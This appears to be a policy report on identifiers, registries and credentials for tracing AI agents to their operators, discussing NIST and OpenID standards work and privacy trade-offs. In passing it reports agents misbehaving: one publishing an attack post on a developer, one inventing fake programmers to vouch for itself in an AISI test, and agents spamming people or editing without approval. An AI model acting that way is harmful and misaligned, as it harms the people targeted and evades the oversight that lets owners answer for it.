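In February, Shambaugh called for rules for identifying AI, holding operators liable and tracing agents to their owners, with "platform obligations to enforce these rules". These proposals depend on one another, because a label or a liability law is little use if nobody can find the operator, and only honest operators will register if platforms don't enforce registration.

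In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier that people dealing with the system could use to look up information, such as whom to contact to shut it down. They thought identifiers were most warranted where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by contacting real people.

The agent first needs an identifier that others can't copy. A digital signature is much harder to fake than a number at the foot of an email, which anyone could paste into another message. The operator's software signs each message with a secret key, and the recipient's email program or website checks the signature against a matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

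Shambaugh used a simpler version when he asked MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward. Anyone claiming to be the operator had to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove that the person writing to him controlled the account, but it would not give him their name.

Someone then has to connect the key to an operator. Kalyanasundaram argues in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* that every agent needs a verifiable identity "bound to an accountable owner". South and colleagues describe in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) how this might work with existing login technology. One credential identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third records what the person has authorised the agent to do. A website that receives all three can check whether the agent is acting for someone and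 stays within its permissions.

Several organisations could keep the record of who owns which agent. A hosting platform such as GitHub already has the agent's account and can suspend it, but its record would cover only its own service. A model developer may know a customer's name from a payment card, but it has no record of what the operator does with another company's model. A central registry would work across services, but somebody would have to run it, pay for it and keep it secure.

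The last step is deciding who can look up an agent's owner. With cars, anyone can read the number plate, but the authorities control access to the keeper's name. A registry for agents could publish every owner's name, release a name only on a court order, or forward messages to the owner without revealing who they are. Forwarding would have been enough for Dan Abramov, who only wanted the AI Village to stop spamming people. Someone who wanted to sue would still need the name, and a verified record would make it quicker to get because there would be one place to ask.

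The registry or platform would also need to be able to cancel an identifier. Other services could then refuse the agent's messages without tracking down the machine it runs on.

### The standards work in the United States

No such system was in general use by December 2026, but several groups were working on parts of one. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: to help industry develop standards and help the US lead in international standards bodies, to support open-source protocols for agents, and to advance research on agents' security and identity. NIST's announcement presents the initiative as a way to build trust and avoid "stunted adoption" of agents, so protecting strangers is not its main purpose.

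In a concept paper from the same month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how agents might be identified "in an enterprise architecture", meaning within an organisation's own computer systems. The public could comment until 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told NIST that companies often let an agent sign in with an employee's credentials. The company's logs then can't show whether the employee or the agent took an action, which the foundation calls an "accountability vacuum". Its members had seen private equity firms share credentials this way with AI assistants that had access to email and documents. NIST explained in a blog post on 27 August that sharing credentials undermines accountability.

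However, a company's auditors and a stranger need different things. The auditors already know which company is involved and want to tell the agent from the employee. A stranger may already know that an agent was responsible for the message or attack and want to find the person who answers for it. If MJ Rathbun's operator had let it use their own named account, an auditor would have objected, but Shambaugh would have known whom to contact. The operator instead gave the agent separate accounts, which is better security practice, and nobody could find the owner. A credential that identified both the agent and its owner would suit the auditors and Shambaugh, provided that people outside the company could use it.

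The work was still at an early stage in the autumn. On 27 October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in its series on agent identity. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reports that nobody had ratified a single standard by the middle of the year.

No proposal for controlling what agents may do had clearly won by December, when Flanagan (2026) compared them in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Two of the proposals, from separate teams, are both called AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, which already lets people give one program limited access to their account on another. A third proposal, AIMS, is under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards.

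Matplotlib's maintainers therefore have no settled standard that they could ask every agent to follow. Even a finished NIST standard would generally be voluntary for private users, so a hobbyist could ignore it unless a platform or a law required it.

### What an identifier would have changed for Shambaugh

Suppose that before February 2026, GitHub had required the owners of all automated accounts to register under a verified name, labeled those accounts as automated, and added a button for contacting their owners. If MJ Rathbun's operator had registered, Shambaugh would have seen the label on the pull request without visiting the agent's website. He would still have closed the request, and the agent would still have published its attack.

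Shambaugh then presses the button. GitHub forwards his complaint to the operator and sets a deadline for a reply. If the operator misses it, GitHub suspends the agent's identifier, which stops the agent from posting on its blog or submitting code to other projects through GitHub. In reality, the agent stayed active for days after the attack and nobody claimed it, as The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* also reported. Under this scheme, Shambaugh would have received a reply or seen the agent suspended much sooner, without needing a lawyer or learning the operator's name.

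The scheme could fail at registration, because an operator who wanted to avoid attention could open an ordinary account without disclosing the agent. TomWikiAssist did this on Wikipedia, where the rules already required approval for automated accounts. GitHub would have to detect unregistered agents by their behaviour. An account that works for 59 hours without a break is fairly easy to spot, but an agent can also work slowly and only during office hours.

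Requiring a contact address could fail again when Shambaugh complains. The operator had told the agent to answer comments by itself, so if GitHub forwarded the complaint to the agent's mailbox, the agent might have replied. An apology from the agent would look like a response from its operator. The address would have to belong to the operator, and GitHub might need to check that a person had read the message.

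An identifier tied to a verified name would not show whether the operator had ordered the attack, and the operator could still have deleted the transcripts. A scheme could require operators to keep their logs for a set period, but that would create a large store of private messages, including those from people who had only written to the agent. An identifier also would not settle whether the post was defamatory or whether GitHub should take it down.

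An operator whose verified name was on file might have been more careful and read a few posts before letting the agent publish by itself, which might have prevented the attack. That is only a guess, since Jacobs was willing to discuss his agent, TomWikiAssist, under his own name and still did not review its edits before they went live.

### Self-hosted models, false names and anonymous speech

Shambaugh objected to relying on AI companies because people can run capable models on their own computers. In his first post on The Shamblog, he wrote that OpenClaw had spread to hundreds of thousands of machines, that anyone could set up an agent without registering, and that Moltbook, the agents' network, required only an unverified X account. No developer could attach an identifier to all of those agents, and a machine's owner could remove any identifier that came with the software.

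Platforms can check an account regardless of which model is behind it. GitHub can ask for an owner's name whether the agent runs on a company's servers or on a home computer. This works less well for email, because nobody controls the whole system and people can run their own mail servers. An email provider could warn users about unidentified senders or put their messages in a separate folder, but this would also penalise many ordinary people who write to a stranger for the first time.

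False names are harder to deal with. The agent in the AISI test invented two programmers and had one vouch for the other, so a form that only asked for a name would not have stopped it. A platform could ask for a payment card or a government document, but criminals can steal these, and an operator can pay somebody else to register. A false registration could also put an innocent person's name on an agent's attack, so the registry would have to let people dispute a record, and a court should treat the record as evidence of who the operator was, not as proof.

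If the check applies only to agents, an agent can avoid it by claiming to be a person, so a platform that is serious about enforcement may end up asking everyone to prove who they are. Adler and colleagues proposed a partial solution in *Personhood credentials* (2024). An issuer confirms that somebody is a real person and gives them a credential that proves this to websites without revealing their name. The person might also authorise an agent to act under it. If the agent misbehaved, the website could refuse that credential in future, though a victim who wanted compensation would still need some way to reach the person.

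Many people have good reasons to avoid giving their names. Wikipedia's editors often use pseudonyms, and some programmers live in countries where their work could get them into trouble. A central list of names would attract hackers, and governments could demand access to it. MJ Rathbun's operator might have received threats if such a list had been public. These risks are good reasons to forward messages to operators by default and to release a name only after a court has examined the claim.

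Anonymity is easier to defend for a person speaking than for software that messages hundreds of strangers on its own. A platform could leave ordinary anonymous accounts alone and require a verified owner only for permission to post automatically or contact people in bulk. That would cover the Christmas emails and an agent submitting code to many projects. But an agent can do serious harm with a single blog post. To cover the attack on Shambaugh, the rule would also have to apply to publishing, and the host would then have to decide whether a person or a program wrote each anonymous post.
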